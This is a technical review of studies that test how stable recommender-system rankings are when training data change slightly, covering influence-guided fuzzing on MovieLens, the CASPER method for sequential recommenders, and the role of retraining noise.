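Shriver and colleagues test whether the influence scores help by comparing each heuristic with random changes of the same type. ARAND adds ratings with random values for random users and items, RRAND removes random ratings, and CRAND changes random ratings to the lowest value. The types are matched because adding ratings could affect an algorithm very differently from removing them, regardless of whose ratings they are. For example, CMU and CRAND both set ratings to the minimum, so they are meant to differ only in whose ratings they change.

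AMA and ARAND are not perfectly matched, because AMA adds only the lowest rating while ARAND draws its ratings at random. If AMA causes more change, the reason could be the choice of film or the lower ratings. A baseline that adds one-star ratings to random films would separate these two effects.

A more general problem is that comparing these strategies with the random baselines does not separate the effect of influence from the effect of concentrating the changes. In a set of 100 modifications, AMU, RMU and CMU alter one user's ratings, and ALI and AMA alter one film's, while the random baselines spread theirs across the table. Changing 100 ratings by one person might disturb the lists more, or less, than changing one rating each by 100 people, even if that person were chosen arbitrarily. To isolate the effect of influence, a tester would pick a user at random and make all the changes to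 that user's ratings. The problem disappears with sets of one modification. Unless very few items fall within AMR's range, it hardly applies to AMR either, because AMR draws a new user and item each time.

### When the algorithm is unknown

A tester can calculate influence scores without knowing how the recommender works, but choosing a suitable score is harder without that knowledge. For example, attribute influence is a poor guide to an algorithm that doesn't use attributes. For a black-box recommender, Shriver and colleagues propose a portfolio of heuristics. The tester sets the number of modifications, n, chooses several heuristics, and takes one modification from each in turn until there are n.

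Shriver and colleagues' portfolio, APORTFOLIO, combines the four heuristics that add ratings: AMU, ALI, AMR and AMA. Each heuristic contributes 25 modifications to a set of 100. In a set of ten, two heuristics contribute three each and the other two contribute two each. The researchers did not test the portfolio with a single modification, since that would amount to picking one heuristic.

When the heuristics are mixed, only a quarter of the modifications come from the one that suits the algorithm. A team could instead run each heuristic separately and keep the worst result. With 100 sets per heuristic and two minutes per retraining, that takes about 13 hours on one machine, compared with just over three for the mixed sets. A team with time to spare would learn more from the separate runs, which also show what kind of influence the recommender is sensitive to. Neither approach helps if the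 right heuristic is missing. APORTFOLIO contains no removals or changes, so it can't expose a system that is sensitive only to those.

### One round of scoring, then sampling

Unlike the best-known fuzzers, influence-guided fuzzing doesn't use the results of one test to choose the next set of changes. It trains the recommender once on the original data, which the oracle requires anyway, and calculates the scores. It then draws as many modification sets as the tester wants from those scores before retraining the recommender with each set applied.

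Coverage-guided fuzzers find bugs by trying many inputs, as Herrera notes in *State Space Search in Fuzzing*. American Fuzzy Lop, a widely used fuzzer released in 2013, keeps a queue of inputs to alter. If an altered input reaches code that no earlier input has reached, the fuzzer adds it to the queue. The fuzzer can therefore reach code deep in a program through many small steps, most of which achieve nothing on their own.

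Such a search depends on fast runs. American Fuzzy Lop can start hundreds of processes a second. At 200 a second, it would complete 24,000 runs in the two minutes that a recommender takes to retrain once on MovieLens 100K. Code coverage would also be a poor signal, because a training program executes much the same code whatever the ratings are. The fuzzer would have to use the distance between the old and new recommendation lists as feedback, which a tester can measure only after retraining.

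Generating modifications, by contrast, takes very little time. In Shriver and colleagues' measurements, averaged over 100 trials, AMU, ALI and AMR took 0.46 to 0.61 seconds to produce a single addition and 1.6 to 1.8 seconds to produce a set of 100. Random choice (ARAND) took about as long for one addition, at 0.54 seconds, and slightly longer for 100, at 2.02 seconds. AMA was the slowest, at 3.1 to 3.8 seconds, because it repeatedly adds up the genre weights of every film, but even 3.8 seconds is only about 3% of the time it takes to retrain. Removals and changes took about as long as additions.

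Retraining takes up nearly all the computing time. The main experiment covered nine heuristics (six guided and three random), three set sizes and four recommenders, with 100 sets for each combination. That comes to 10,800 retrainings, or 15 days on one machine at two minutes each. Influence scores save time because they are calculated by counting instead of retraining. A tester could measure a user's influence directly by deleting all of that user's ratings, retraining and comparing the lists. Doing this for all 943 users would take about 31 hours, which is feasible on a dataset of this size, but doing it for each of the 100,000 ratings would take 139 days.

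One drawback of scoring once is that all 100 sets from AMU, RMU or CMU concern the same user. Because the score attributes recommendations to users only loosely, it might pick an unimportant user, and the tester would then learn nothing about the others.

The scores also go out of date. In the worked example, Finn led Grace by 3 to 2. Once his rating of Laura is removed, Eva's recommendation is Metropolis, which Grace has also rated, and Grace has no recommendation. On the new lists, Grace scores 3 and Finn scores 2. RMU would still keep removing Finn's ratings until the set was complete, because updating the scores requires new lists, which require retraining.

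A search with feedback would retrain after each step, keep the modification if it increased the distance, and build on it. This might find more destabilising sets than sampling does, but the steps have to run in sequence. A hundred steps take over three hours on any number of machines, whereas a hundred sets drawn in advance can run on a hundred machines in the time of one retraining. Progress could also be hard to detect. If no single addition removes anyone's first recommendation, TopOut is 0 for every addition and gives no basis for choosing between them. A finer measure such as Finite RBO would help, as long as the differences it detects are not just retraining noise.

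Testers could also use feedback in batches. They might make a set of ten random removals for each of the 20 highest-scoring users, retrain once per set in parallel, and spend the rest of their time on the users whose sets changed the most lists. On one machine, the first batch would take about 40 minutes.

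## How much instability did influence-guided fuzzing find?

In their most striking result, Shriver and colleagues added ten ratings to MovieLens 100K, and 44% of users lost their first recommendation. With another recommender, their influence-guided additions had less effect than random ones.

The experiments covered four algorithms. User-User and Item-Item are the neighbour-based methods described earlier, FunkSVD is a matrix factorisation model, and LightFM is a hybrid that also learns from each film's genres. The first three come from LensKit, a toolkit for recommender research, and LightFM needed only minor adaptation to work with the same data. Each result is the average TopOut (the share of users whose first film leaves their top ten) over 100 sets of 1, 10 or 100 modifications. These set sizes are 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the ratings.

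The researchers divided each heuristic's average by that of a random baseline, so a ratio above 1 means that guidance helped. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, they used Welch's t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with its likely sampling error:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/100 + s₂²/100).

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average TopOut values for the two groups of 100 sets, and s₁² and s₂² are their variances. Unlike the ordinary t-test, Welch's version allows the variances to differ. They often do here, because random sets may change almost nothing while guided sets change a lot.

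### Results by algorithm

**FunkSVD** was the most sensitive to additions. With a single addition, only AMR, which adds ratings to films whose average is close to the most influential rating value, did better than random. With 10 and 100 additions, ALI, which adds ratings to the least influential film, also did better than random. Removing or changing the most influential user's ratings was also effective, but only in sets of 100.

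On **User-User**, three of the six heuristics beat the random baseline for at least one set size. AMR did best with a single addition, which caused 128 times as much instability as a random one.

Guided additions had little effect on **Item-Item**, but removing ratings from the most influential user (RMU) caused 6.3 times as much instability as the random baseline, and lowering that user's ratings to one star (CMU) caused 13.4 times as much.

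On **LightFM**, the heuristics based on users, items and rating values did about as well as random when adding ratings. Only AMA, which gives one-star ratings to a film with influential genres, did better, by a factor of 1.3 with ten additions and 3.2 with 100. Multiplying these factors by the random averages gives about 14 and 33 of the 943 users. Even some of that may be retraining noise, since the random average did not rise with the number of additions.

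Shriver and colleagues summarise this as success on three of the four algorithms, which is accurate for additions. When removals and changes are included, at least one heuristic beat random on every algorithm, but a tester would have had to try several heuristics to find it.

The researchers published a full table of absolute values only for the portfolio, which mixes the four heuristics that add ratings. The ratios in the last column are calculated from those values.

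| Recommender | Additions | TopOut, random | TopOut, portfolio | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-User | 10 | 0.0030 | 0.0356 | 12 |
| User-User | 100 | 0.0313 | 0.2578 | 8.2 |
| Item-Item | 10 | 0.0024 | 0.0002 | 0.1 |
| Item-Item | 100 | 0.0267 | 0.0087 | 0.3 |
| FunkSVD | 10 | 0.000011 | 0.1307 | 12,000 |
| FunkSVD | 100 | 0.0534 | 0.7690 | 14 |
| LightFM | 10 | 0.0115 | 0.0125 | 1.1 |
| LightFM | 100 | 0.0109 | 0.0177 | 1.6 |

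The rows for ten additions give the best argument for guided search. FunkSVD is by far the most stable of the four algorithms when tested with random additions, but the least stable when tested with the portfolio, with 123 users losing their first recommendation in an average set. A team that relied on random tests to choose the most stable algorithm would therefore have picked the one that guided search found to be the least stable.

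The Item-Item rows show the opposite risk, that a tester who trusted the portfolio would overestimate the system's stability. With 100 additions, about 25 users lost their first film under random fuzzing, but only eight did under the portfolio. One possible reason is that 100 random additions reach about 97 different films, while the portfolio reaches at most 52, because ALI and AMA each put all 25 of their ratings on a single film. But this can't explain the tenfold gap between the two methods with ten additions, where the portfolio still reaches about seven films. Shriver and colleagues note only that none of the heuristics that add ratings did well on Item-Item.

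### The 40,000-fold increase

The 44% figure comes from AMR with ten additions on FunkSVD. Shriver and colleagues describe it as "a 40000x increase over random", but that ratio is much less informative than the percentage.

The random average for the same test is 0.000011. The researchers retrained the model on 100 random sets and compared 943 lists each time, for a total of 94,300 comparisons. One loss in 94,300 comparisons is 0.0000106, which rounds to the reported average, so one user lost a first recommendation once in the whole random test. AMR caused about 41,500 such losses in the same number of comparisons, and the headline ratio is that number divided by one.

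A ratio with a single event in the denominator is extremely fragile. If random fuzzing had displaced two first recommendations, the ratio would have been about 20,000. If it had displaced none, the ratio would have been undefined, and the researchers would have plotted the result at a special mark at the top of their chart, as they did for other baselines of zero. If one of the 100 random sets had done as much damage as an average AMR set, the random average would have been 0.0044 and the ratio 100.

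The one loss in the random test may have been the trivial case in which the added rating is a user's own rating of their first-ranked film, rather than instability. Of the 1,486,126 empty cells in the table, 943 are for a user's first-ranked film. The test added 1,000 ratings, so the expected number of such cases is 0.63, and the chance of at least one is 47%.

Affecting 44% of users is a large effect for a change to 0.01% of the data, whatever the random baseline was. Ten ratings can belong to at most ten users, or about 1% of the total, so nearly all of the roughly 415 users affected in an average set had none of their own ratings changed.

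### Ten films with nothing but fives

Shriver and colleagues believe that AMR can affect many people with few ratings on FunkSVD and User-User because the most influential rating value for each is at an end of the scale, 5.0 for FunkSVD and 1.0 for User-User. For the other two recommenders, the most influential value was closer to the middle, and AMR did poorly. Shriver and colleagues do not explain why an extreme value should make a system easier to disturb.

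The likely explanation is that AMR finds films with very few ratings. *Collaborative Filtering in Recommender Systems*, an introduction by the company dida, finds that most films in MovieLens 100K have very few ratings. *Explore data*, a tutorial that uses a copy of the same dataset, finds spikes at both ends of the distribution of films' average ratings and suggests that the films in those spikes had too few ratings.

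Only eleven films in the dataset average more than 4.5 stars. Ten average exactly 5, and *Pather Panchali* averages 4.62. AMR picks films within 0.05 of the influential value, so on FunkSVD it was choosing from the ten films whose ratings were all five stars. Such films almost certainly have very few ratings. Even if half of all viewers would give a film five stars, the chance that ten viewers all do so is about one in a thousand. There is also little reason to expect large audiences for titles such as *Santa with Muscles* and *They Made Me a Criminal*.

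A single new rating can sharply lower the average of such a film. FunkSVD has little other data on the film, so its prediction probably follows the average closely. If the film was first on most users' lists, one rating could remove it from all of those lists.

A rough model can test whether this would produce the published numbers. Suppose a share s of users have one of the ten films in first place, and any new rating below five pushes that film out of their top ten. Each AMR addition goes to a given film with probability 1/10 and is below five with probability 4/5, so it dislodges that film with probability 0.08. The chance that at least one of n additions does so is 1 − 0.92ⁿ, which is 0.57 for ten additions. To match the observed 0.44, s must be 0.78. The table shows the model's predictions for the other FunkSVD tests. For the portfolio, it counts only the AMR additions (25 in a set of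 100, and two or three in a set of ten).

| Test on FunkSVD | Predicted TopOut | Observed TopOut |
|---|---|---|
| AMR, 10 additions | 0.44 (used to set s) | 0.44 |
| Portfolio, 10 additions | 0.12 or 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Portfolio, 100 additions | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Random, 100 additions | 0.038 | 0.053 |
| Random, 10 additions | 0.004 | 0.00001 |

The first three predictions are close for such a simple model. The last is far from the observed result, but it is an average over an event that rarely happens. If most users share the same first film, 1,000 random additions would dislodge it only 0.5 times on average, and the chance that they never do is about 60%. In that case the random result was likely, but repeating the test many times would bring the random average up to about 0.004. AMR's advantage over random would then be roughly 110-fold.

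This is an inference from published averages, and another mechanism could produce similar numbers. Anyone could check it by training FunkSVD once on the public dataset and counting which films come first. If it is correct, AMR found a real but mundane fault: for most users, the top recommendation was a film that hardly anyone had rated. A developer could have discovered this by reading the lists, without any retraining.

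It would also mean that the 44% is partly due to the additions being concentrated on a few films. AMR usually spreads them over many, but here it was limited to ten.

The same explanation may hold for User-User, because films that average close to 1.0 probably have few ratings too. But it is odd for a recommender to list more films averaging about one star than films averaging about four, and Shriver and colleagues do not comment on it. A tester who got this result should look at those films before counting the instability, because the system may have a fault in how it predicts ratings.

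### Does the heuristic have to match the algorithm?

On their conference poster, Shriver and colleagues conclude that guided fuzzing works especially well when the influence model matches the algorithm. This makes sense because changing the data disturbs a ranking only if the algorithm uses what has changed.

AMA fits this well, since it beat random on LightFM, the only one of the four that uses genres, but not on the other three. This result is the most useful in practice, because a developer usually knows whether a system uses item attributes and can skip AMA if it does not.

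The other results fit less well. If matching alone explained the results, User-User should be most sensitive to influential users and Item-Item to influential items. But the 128-fold result on User-User came from rating values. On Item-Item, adding ratings to the least influential film did not help, while changing the ratings of one influential user had the largest effect. Shriver and colleagues conjecture that rating values matter more in these systems than relationships between users or items. The experiment can't confirm this, because none of the heuristics removed or changed the ratings of an influential item.

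The type of modification seems to matter at least as much as the type of influence. On Item-Item, AMU did poorly while RMU and CMU did well, although all three target the same user. The portfolio contains only additions, so it left out the two types of modification that worked on Item-Item.

### Statistical and practical limits

Six heuristics, three set sizes and four algorithms make 72 comparisons with a random baseline. Shriver and colleagues call a result significant if p is below 0.05 and mention no correction for the number of tests. If no heuristic had any effect, about 3.6 of the 72 comparisons would still be significant by chance. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require p below 0.0007.

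The largest effects would easily survive this. TopOut lies between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation for AMR on FunkSVD can't be much above 0.5. The standard error of its average is therefore at most about 0.05, which puts t near 9 or higher. Smaller effects, such as AMA's 1.3-fold advantage on LightFM with ten additions, might not survive.

A significant result also may not extend to other users, because all 100 CMU sets alter the same person's ratings. The effect on Item-Item, for example, might not hold for the second or third most influential user.

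It is also unclear which random modifications the researchers used as the baseline. According to the text, each ratio uses the baseline of the same type, so CMU is compared with random changes. But according to the caption of the main chart and the text's description of the t-tests, the baseline is always random additions. This makes no difference for the heuristics that add ratings, but it could matter a lot for removals and changes. If the 13.4-fold figure for CMU on Item-Item is relative to 100 random additions, about 36% of users lost their first film. If it is relative to random changes, the percentage cannot be calculated, because the paper does not give that baseline's average.

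All the results come from one small dataset of ratings made between September 1997 and April 1998. GroupLens, the research group that published it, included only people who had rated at least 20 films, so it lacks new users, whose lists depend on very little data. The artificial ratings were also harsher than real ones. About a fifth of random ratings are one star, compared with 6% of the real ratings (6,110 of 100,000, according to RecSysWiki's *MovieLens 100k Details*).

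Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment or applied the six heuristics to later neural and sequential models. Shriver's thesis is an earlier version of this work, so it is not independent confirmation. The closest later study, by Oh and colleagues, uses a different search method and a different measure.

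## Can one changed interaction reorder everyone's list?

Shriver and colleagues needed ten new ratings to displace the first recommendation of 44% of users. The algorithms they tested ignore the order in which people rate films. Oh and colleagues studied sequential recommenders, which use the order of a person's past interactions to predict the next item, and changed only one interaction. Rankings shifted noticeably even when they picked that interaction at random. On two of their four models, the shift was much larger when they picked it with CASPER, a search method they designed for this purpose.

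### One change, two trainings

All four models are neural networks. LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes a history one item at a time and keeps a running summary. LatentCross, a model that YouTube has used, is also recurrent and uses context such as the time between interactions. JODIE links recurrent networks that learn a description of each user and each item. TiSASRec uses self-attention, a mechanism that sets how much weight each earlier item gets.

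The four datasets contained LastFM music plays (1.29 million interactions), Foursquare check-ins (192,602), Wikipedia page edits (142,143) and Reddit posts (134,489). Each had between 980 and 4,675 users, all with at least ten interactions. The researchers trained each model on the first 90% of every user's history and had it rank the whole catalogue for each interaction in the remaining 10%. They then deleted one training interaction, inserted one, or replaced the item in one, retrained the model with the same settings and random seed, and calculated Rank List Sensitivity. This measure is averaged over test interactions, so active users dominate it. A user with 1,000 interactions contributes about 100 lists, while a user with ten contributes one.

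After a single random deletion, most RBO scores were between 0.75 and 0.95, and a few were below 0.6. Oh and colleagues claim that every user's list changed. An average below 1 shows only that some did, but the way these models are trained makes the claim plausible. Training goes through the data in batches and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its scores, after each batch. If one interaction in a batch is different, the adjustment is slightly different, so the next batch starts from different parameters, and the difference carries through the rest of the training. Because users share these parameters, everyone's scores shift a little. With 5,597 places to rank on Foursquare, even a tiny shift will probably swap two adjacent places somewhere on every list.

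A second reason, according to Oh and colleagues, is that training pushes the true next item towards the top but does not constrain the order of the other items, so they are easy to rearrange. At least nine items in any top-ten list are these other items, so rearranging them could change what people see.

### CASPER

Finding the most disruptive deletion on Foursquare by trial and error would take about 173,000 retrainings. CASPER replaces them with a count:

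1. Treat every training interaction as a point in a graph.
2. Draw an arrow from each interaction to the next one by the same user, and another to the next one with the same item.
3. For each interaction, count all the interactions that can be reached by following arrows, including the starting one. Oh and colleagues call these its descendants.
4. Change the interaction with the most descendants and retrain.

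Suppose that three people check in at four places, in this order.

| No. | User | Place | Next by the same user | Next at the same place | Descendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ivo | Museum | 6 | none | 3 |
| 2 | Jana | Park | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | Karl | Park | 5 | none | 3 |
| 4 | Jana | Café | none | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | Karl | Cinema | 7 | none | 2 |
| 6 | Ivo | Café | none | 7 | 2 |
| 7 | Karl | Café | none | none | 1 |

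One arrow from Jana's visit to the park (2) leads to her visit to the café (4), then to Ivo's (6) and Karl's (7). The other leads to Karl's visit to the park (3), then to the cinema (5) and the café (7). Including Jana's park visit, that makes six different interactions, so CASPER would change that visit. Ivo's trip to the museum happened earlier but has only three descendants, because nobody else went there.

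An interaction always has more descendants than any interaction it points to, so the one with the most descendants must have no arrow pointing to it. In the example, only numbers 1 and 2 qualify, so CASPER can skip the other five. On LastFM data, Oh and colleagues found that CASPER's running time grew almost in proportion to the size of the dataset, from 10,000 to a million interactions. Like influence-guided fuzzing, CASPER needs the training data but not the model's internals. It only has to know how much of each user's history the model reads. LSTM and TiSASRec were limited to 50 items per user, so their graphs cover only each user's latest 50 interactions.

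The graph does not quite match the explanation based on batches. If a discrepancy spreads through shared parameters, changing Ivo's museum visit should affect everything trained after it, whether or not arrows connect them. The arrows are a better fit for JODIE, which keeps a description of each user and each item. In a large dataset, most early interactions probably lead to nearly everything that follows, so many candidates would have almost the same count. Deleting the first interaction in the whole dataset would be a useful control, but the closest baseline in the study deletes the first interaction of a random user, who may have joined late. Without that control, it is hard to tell how much the graph improves on simply choosing an early interaction.

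### Results on Foursquare

The table gives the average RBO over three repetitions. Lower scores mean less stable rankings.

| Change to one interaction | LSTM | TiSASRec | JODIE | LatentCross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at random | 0.780 | 0.912 | 0.832 | 0.934 |
| Delete a random user's first | 0.788 | 0.878 | 0.821 | 0.856 |
| Delete a random user's last | 0.776 | 0.852 | 0.842 | 0.961 |
| Delete with CASPER | 0.771 | 0.845 | 0.790 | 0.666 |
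| Replace at random | 0.780 | 0.914 | 0.941 | 0.949 |
| Replace with CASPER, using an unpopular item | 0.762 | 0.847 | 0.523 | 0.519 |

LatentCross had the highest score of the four after a random deletion and the lowest after CASPER's deletion. The same reversal occurred with FunkSVD on MovieLens. On the other three datasets, CASPER also lowered LatentCross's score more than any other method did.

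Replacing the item in the selected interaction with an unpopular one lowered LatentCross's score to 0.52, compared with 0.95 for a random replacement. That comparison holds however the study weighted the ranks, but whether 0.52 amounts to a complete shuffle depends on the weighting, which remains unresolved.

Guiding the search helps much more on some models than on others. On LSTM it makes little difference, because the scores are nearly the same whatever the researchers changed. Oh and colleagues attribute the weaker results on LSTM and TiSASRec to the 50-item limit, which shortens the chains of arrows. On JODIE, another method did better than CASPER at deletions, scoring 0.72 against 0.79. It takes a fake user designed by an existing attack, finds the most similar real user and deletes that user's first interaction.

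The researchers also tried TracIn, which uses the model's gradients to find the interaction that most reduced the model's error during training. On LatentCross, deleting that interaction gave a score of 0.963, so it disturbed the rankings less than a random deletion did. Evidently, an interaction that helps the model learn to predict need not be important for the order of the lists.

Oh and colleagues suggest that unpopular items work best as replacements because they change the user's representation the most. If so, popular items should do less damage than random ones. On LatentCross they did more: the score was 0.54 with popular items and 0.61 with random ones, where lower means more damage. JODIE shows the same pattern. Their table gives no measure of spread, and three repetitions are too few to explain differences of this size.

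CASPER also deleted up to eight interactions from the data for LatentCross, and the effect grew almost in proportion to the number deleted.

### The same accuracy with different lists

The random deletions hardly affected accuracy. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over all test interactions, of 1 divided by the rank of the true next item. It fell from 0.8250 to 0.8241 for LSTM and stayed at 0.8212 for TiSASRec. The largest difference was in recall, the share of cases in which the true item made the top ten. JODIE's recall fell from 0.8860 to 0.8828. The paper does not specify the dataset for these figures and gives no accuracy figures for CASPER's changes, so it is unclear whether accuracy also stayed nearly the same when the rankings changed the most.

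MRR depends only on the true item's position in each list. If that item stays first and nine new items replace the rest of a top ten, its reciprocal rank is still 1, but the Jaccard similarity of the two lists is 1/19, or about 0.05. With an MRR above 0.8, the true item must usually be first or close to it, so a service that plays the top song automatically would behave much as before, though a page that displays ten places to visit could look quite different.

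*The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems* (Betello, 2024) found a similar split with much larger changes to the data. It added fake users numbering 1% to 20% of the real ones. Some picked items at random, and others favoured popular items, unpopular items or a single film genre. Accuracy for real users stayed fairly stable, but only about half of their recommended items stayed the same on MovieLens, and almost none did on a dataset of Tokyo check-ins. The fake users did not noticeably promote the items they favoured. On MovieLens 100K, popular items made up 5.73% of the lists without fake users and 5.68% with fake users who favoured popular items. Checking whether an item had been successfully promoted would therefore not have revealed the instability either.

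Average accuracy can also hide changes in accuracy for individual users. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026) gave two systems that re-sort a list the same candidate items in three different orders. Average accuracy did not differ significantly, because gains for some users offset losses for others. But for 26.8% of users in one system and 34.9% in the other, the order determined whether the right item made the top ten. This test changed the input to trained models without retraining them, but gains and losses could also cancel out when the training data change.

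The problem extends to lists that people use for costly decisions. *From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026) describes a model that proposes molecules for laboratory tests against a given protein. Three versions that differed only in their random seed had almost the same accuracy (average precision of 0.908 to 0.922). Yet any two of them shared only about two of their top ten molecules, so a laboratory would have tested mostly different molecules depending on the seed.

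### Users who already had poor recommendations

Oh and colleagues divided users into three groups by how accurately LatentCross predicted their next items: the top 20%, the bottom 20% and everyone in between. After CASPER's deletion, the top-ten lists of the bottom 20% changed the most on both Foursquare and LastFM. On Foursquare, the same was true for all the other methods of choosing which interaction to delete.

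A likely explanation is that the model gives many items nearly equal scores for these users. Oh and colleagues cite a similar result by Black and Fredrikson for classifiers, where removing one training example mainly affects low-confidence predictions.

Part of the gap comes from the comparison itself. For a well-served user, the true item tends to appear on both lists, so the lists usually share at least one item. But two top-ten lists that share only that item have a similarity of just 0.05, so this overlap can't explain a large difference.

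Oh and colleagues regard the pattern as a fairness problem, because the same people get both poor and unstable recommendations. In a medical setting, a patient whose suggested treatment depends on a stranger's record should probably not follow the suggestion, though swapping one bad list for another may do little harm in other settings. Accuracy on the original data gives testers a rough guide to which users to check first. Reporting stability separately for the worst-served fifth of users requires no additional training.

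### Early or late?

Oh and colleagues developed CASPER after testing how the position of a changed interaction affects rankings. On LatentCross, they changed a random user's first interaction, a random user's last interaction, or any interaction, ten times each. Changing the first interaction destabilised rankings the most and changing the last did so the least, whether they deleted, replaced or inserted an interaction. Replacing a first interaction gave an RBO of 0.84, compared with 0.985 for a last interaction.

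Betello and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They removed between one and ten items from the start, middle or end of every user's history and compared the top-20 lists. They tested SASRec, which uses self-attention, and GRU4Rec, which is recurrent. The table shows their detailed published results, which are for ten removed items. NDCG is an accuracy score that gives more credit the closer the true item is to the top.

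| Model and data | Items removed from | Change in NDCG | Finite RBO | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, MovieLens 1M | Start | −0.07% | 0.399 | 0.368 |
| | Middle | −0.73% | 0.385 | 0.356 |
| | End | −56.0% | 0.080 | 0.106 |
| GRU4Rec, Foursquare New York | Start | −0.94% | 0.105 | 0.075 |
| | Middle | −0.44% | 0.110 | 0.074 |
| | End | −7.39% | 0.089 | 0.062 |

Betello and colleagues acknowledge the contradiction and attribute it to the different set-up. The most obvious difference is the amount of data removed. They removed ten items from each of 6,040 users, about 6% of MovieLens 1M, while Oh and colleagues changed one interaction in 192,602. One deletion tests how far a tiny disturbance spreads, but 60,400 deletions also deprive the model of information about what people have been doing lately.

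That loss may affect more than training. Betello and colleagues state that they altered only the training data and always tested on the same items, but they don't specify whether the model still received the removed items as input when it made its predictions. If it didn't, it had to predict a person's next film from a history missing the latest ten, and a large drop in accuracy would be unsurprising.

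SASRec would be particularly vulnerable to such a gap. In *Residual Dominance as a Structural Account of Last-Item Reliance*, Kozaki, Sakurai and colleagues (2026) shuffled the histories given to trained models. On sparse datasets, SASRec's accuracy hardly changed when they shuffled everything except the last item, but fell sharply when they moved that one too. On MovieLens 1M, the first kind of shuffle caused a moderate drop and the second a much larger one. They trace this to a step in the network that adds each item's own representation back to the summary of its context, so that the last item dominates the result. GRU4Rec showed a much weaker bias towards the last item. This fits its smaller drop in the table, but the two models in the table also ran on different data, and SASRec's accuracy held up fairly well on the Foursquare datasets. Betello and colleagues suggest that longer histories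 protect those users. Ten items make up 15% of the median history in MovieLens 100K and 6% in the New York dataset.

The two studies disagree more about accuracy than about lists. When Betello and colleagues removed the first ten items, SASRec's NDCG barely changed, but only roughly 11 of the 20 films stayed on a typical list (a Jaccard similarity of 0.368). When they removed the last ten, about four stayed. Early removals changed the lists considerably in this study too. For GRU4Rec in New York, the similarity is so low in all three cases, and so close to what they found when they changed only the random seed, that we can infer little from it about the effect of position.

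The order of training may also differ. CASPER assumes that training uses interactions in chronological order, and Oh and colleagues warn that it may choose poorly for models trained in any other way. Betello and colleagues do not report the order of their batches. If their software shuffled the data, as is common, a person's first film could appear at any point in training and would have no advantage from being first.

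Even with training in time order, the head start is small. Oh and colleagues trained for up to 50 epochs, each of which is one pass through the data. By the end of the first epoch, the model has used both the earliest and the latest interaction, and in a full run 49 epochs remain for either disturbance to spread. Nor does a disturbance necessarily grow as it spreads. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, use an approximation for the effect of leaving out one example at step s. For a model with a single parameter, it amounts to

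change in the final parameter ≈ ηₛ × gₛ × ∏ (1 − ηₜHₜ), over all later steps t,

where g is the gradient of the example's error, η is the step size and H is the curvature of the error at each step. If ηH is 0.01 throughout, 1,000 further steps shrink the disturbance to 0.00004 of its original size. If ηH is −0.01, they magnify it about 21,000 times. An early change therefore does more damage only if the later training amplifies it, or at least doesn't smooth it out.

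Wang and colleagues measured this influence in a small language model that saw its data once. Influence was high very briefly at the start of training, stayed low for most of it, and rose again towards the end. They measured the effect on prediction error, and a recommender that sees its data 50 times may behave differently. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that influence simply declines with time.

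On Foursquare, deleting a random user's first interaction disturbed the rankings more than deleting the last for LatentCross and JODIE. On TiSASRec, deleting the last disturbed them more (0.852, against 0.878 for the first), and on LSTM the two were almost equal. Each of those figures averages only three runs, so the differences could be due to chance, but they don't support a general rule that early interactions matter most. A tester who doesn't know how a model was trained should sample both ends of the histories.

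### Newer sequential and generative models

No one appears to have published a test that changes one interaction, retrains a recent generative recommender and compares everyone's lists. A generative recommender gives each item a short code and produces the code of the next item much as a language model produces the next word. Unlike the fuzzing loop, most recent robustness tests of sequential and generative models make large changes and measure accuracy.

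*AsarRec* (2025) replaced between 10% and 50% of the items in sequences with random ones. *EchoRec* (2026) replaced up to 80% and compared two generative models. The newer model's lead grew from 16.4% on clean data to 54.9% when a fifth of the items were replaced, so the older model lost accuracy faster. Two other studies altered only the test histories. *Quality-Aware Collaborative Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning for Sequential Recommendation* (2026) reports that random deletions and insertions significantly reduced the accuracy of every model it tested, and *Generative Sequential Recommendation via Hierarchical Behavior Modeling* (2025) removed part of the input to generative models. These tests help a developer choose a model that copes with messy data, but none of the scores measures how many items on a list changed.

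A few experiments come closer. In *Disagreement as Signals* (2026), researchers inserted one plausible item into a user's history. This disproportionately shifted a small number of the model's attention heads, the components that weight earlier items, and distorted the predictions. However, a response is partly legitimate because the item went into that user's own history. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) shuffled the histories given to a recommender built on a large language model. Its average accuracy stayed about the same, as did that of SASRec and an older model, BERT4Rec, but its results varied much more than theirs from one shuffle to the next.

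Rank List Sensitivity can measure such effects without retraining. *Does It Look Sequential?* (2024) uses the Jaccard version of this metric to compare the lists that one trained model produces from original and shuffled histories. Applying this comparison to a language-model recommender would take far less computation than repeated training. But it would miss the effect Oh and colleagues were looking for, because changing one person's input to a trained model can't alter another person's list.

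In generative recommenders, one person's data can also affect another's list through the item codes. Some systems derive these codes from interaction data, so that items with similar audiences get similar codes. *A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning* (2026) reports how much the underlying similarities drift in one such system. Its developers sampled a million artists and found the 50 nearest neighbours of each, then repeated this over three weeks. The median artist kept about 37 of the 50, and the least stable tenth kept about 27 or fewer. The developers warn that the codes, and the language model that uses them, may need frequent retraining.

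These figures reflect three weeks of real activity, so they don't show what a single interaction would do. A tester could find out by running the loop twice with the same modification, once with the original codes and once with codes rebuilt from the modified data. Any extra change in the second run would come from rebuilding the codes.

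## Is the data change or the retraining to blame?

A recommender can return different lists when it is retrained on exactly the same data. Many models start from random numbers and process the records in random order, and *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* (2023) names both as sources of variation in recommender experiments. Hardware is another source, because computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor may add thousands of numbers in a different order on each run, and training can magnify the resulting differences.

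Retraining noise is the difference in rankings that comes from the training process rather than from the meaning of a data change. A fuzzer that trains once before a modification and once after it counts this noise as instability. To separate the noise from the effect of the modification, a tester needs to retrain on the unchanged data as a control and measure how much the recommendation lists still change.

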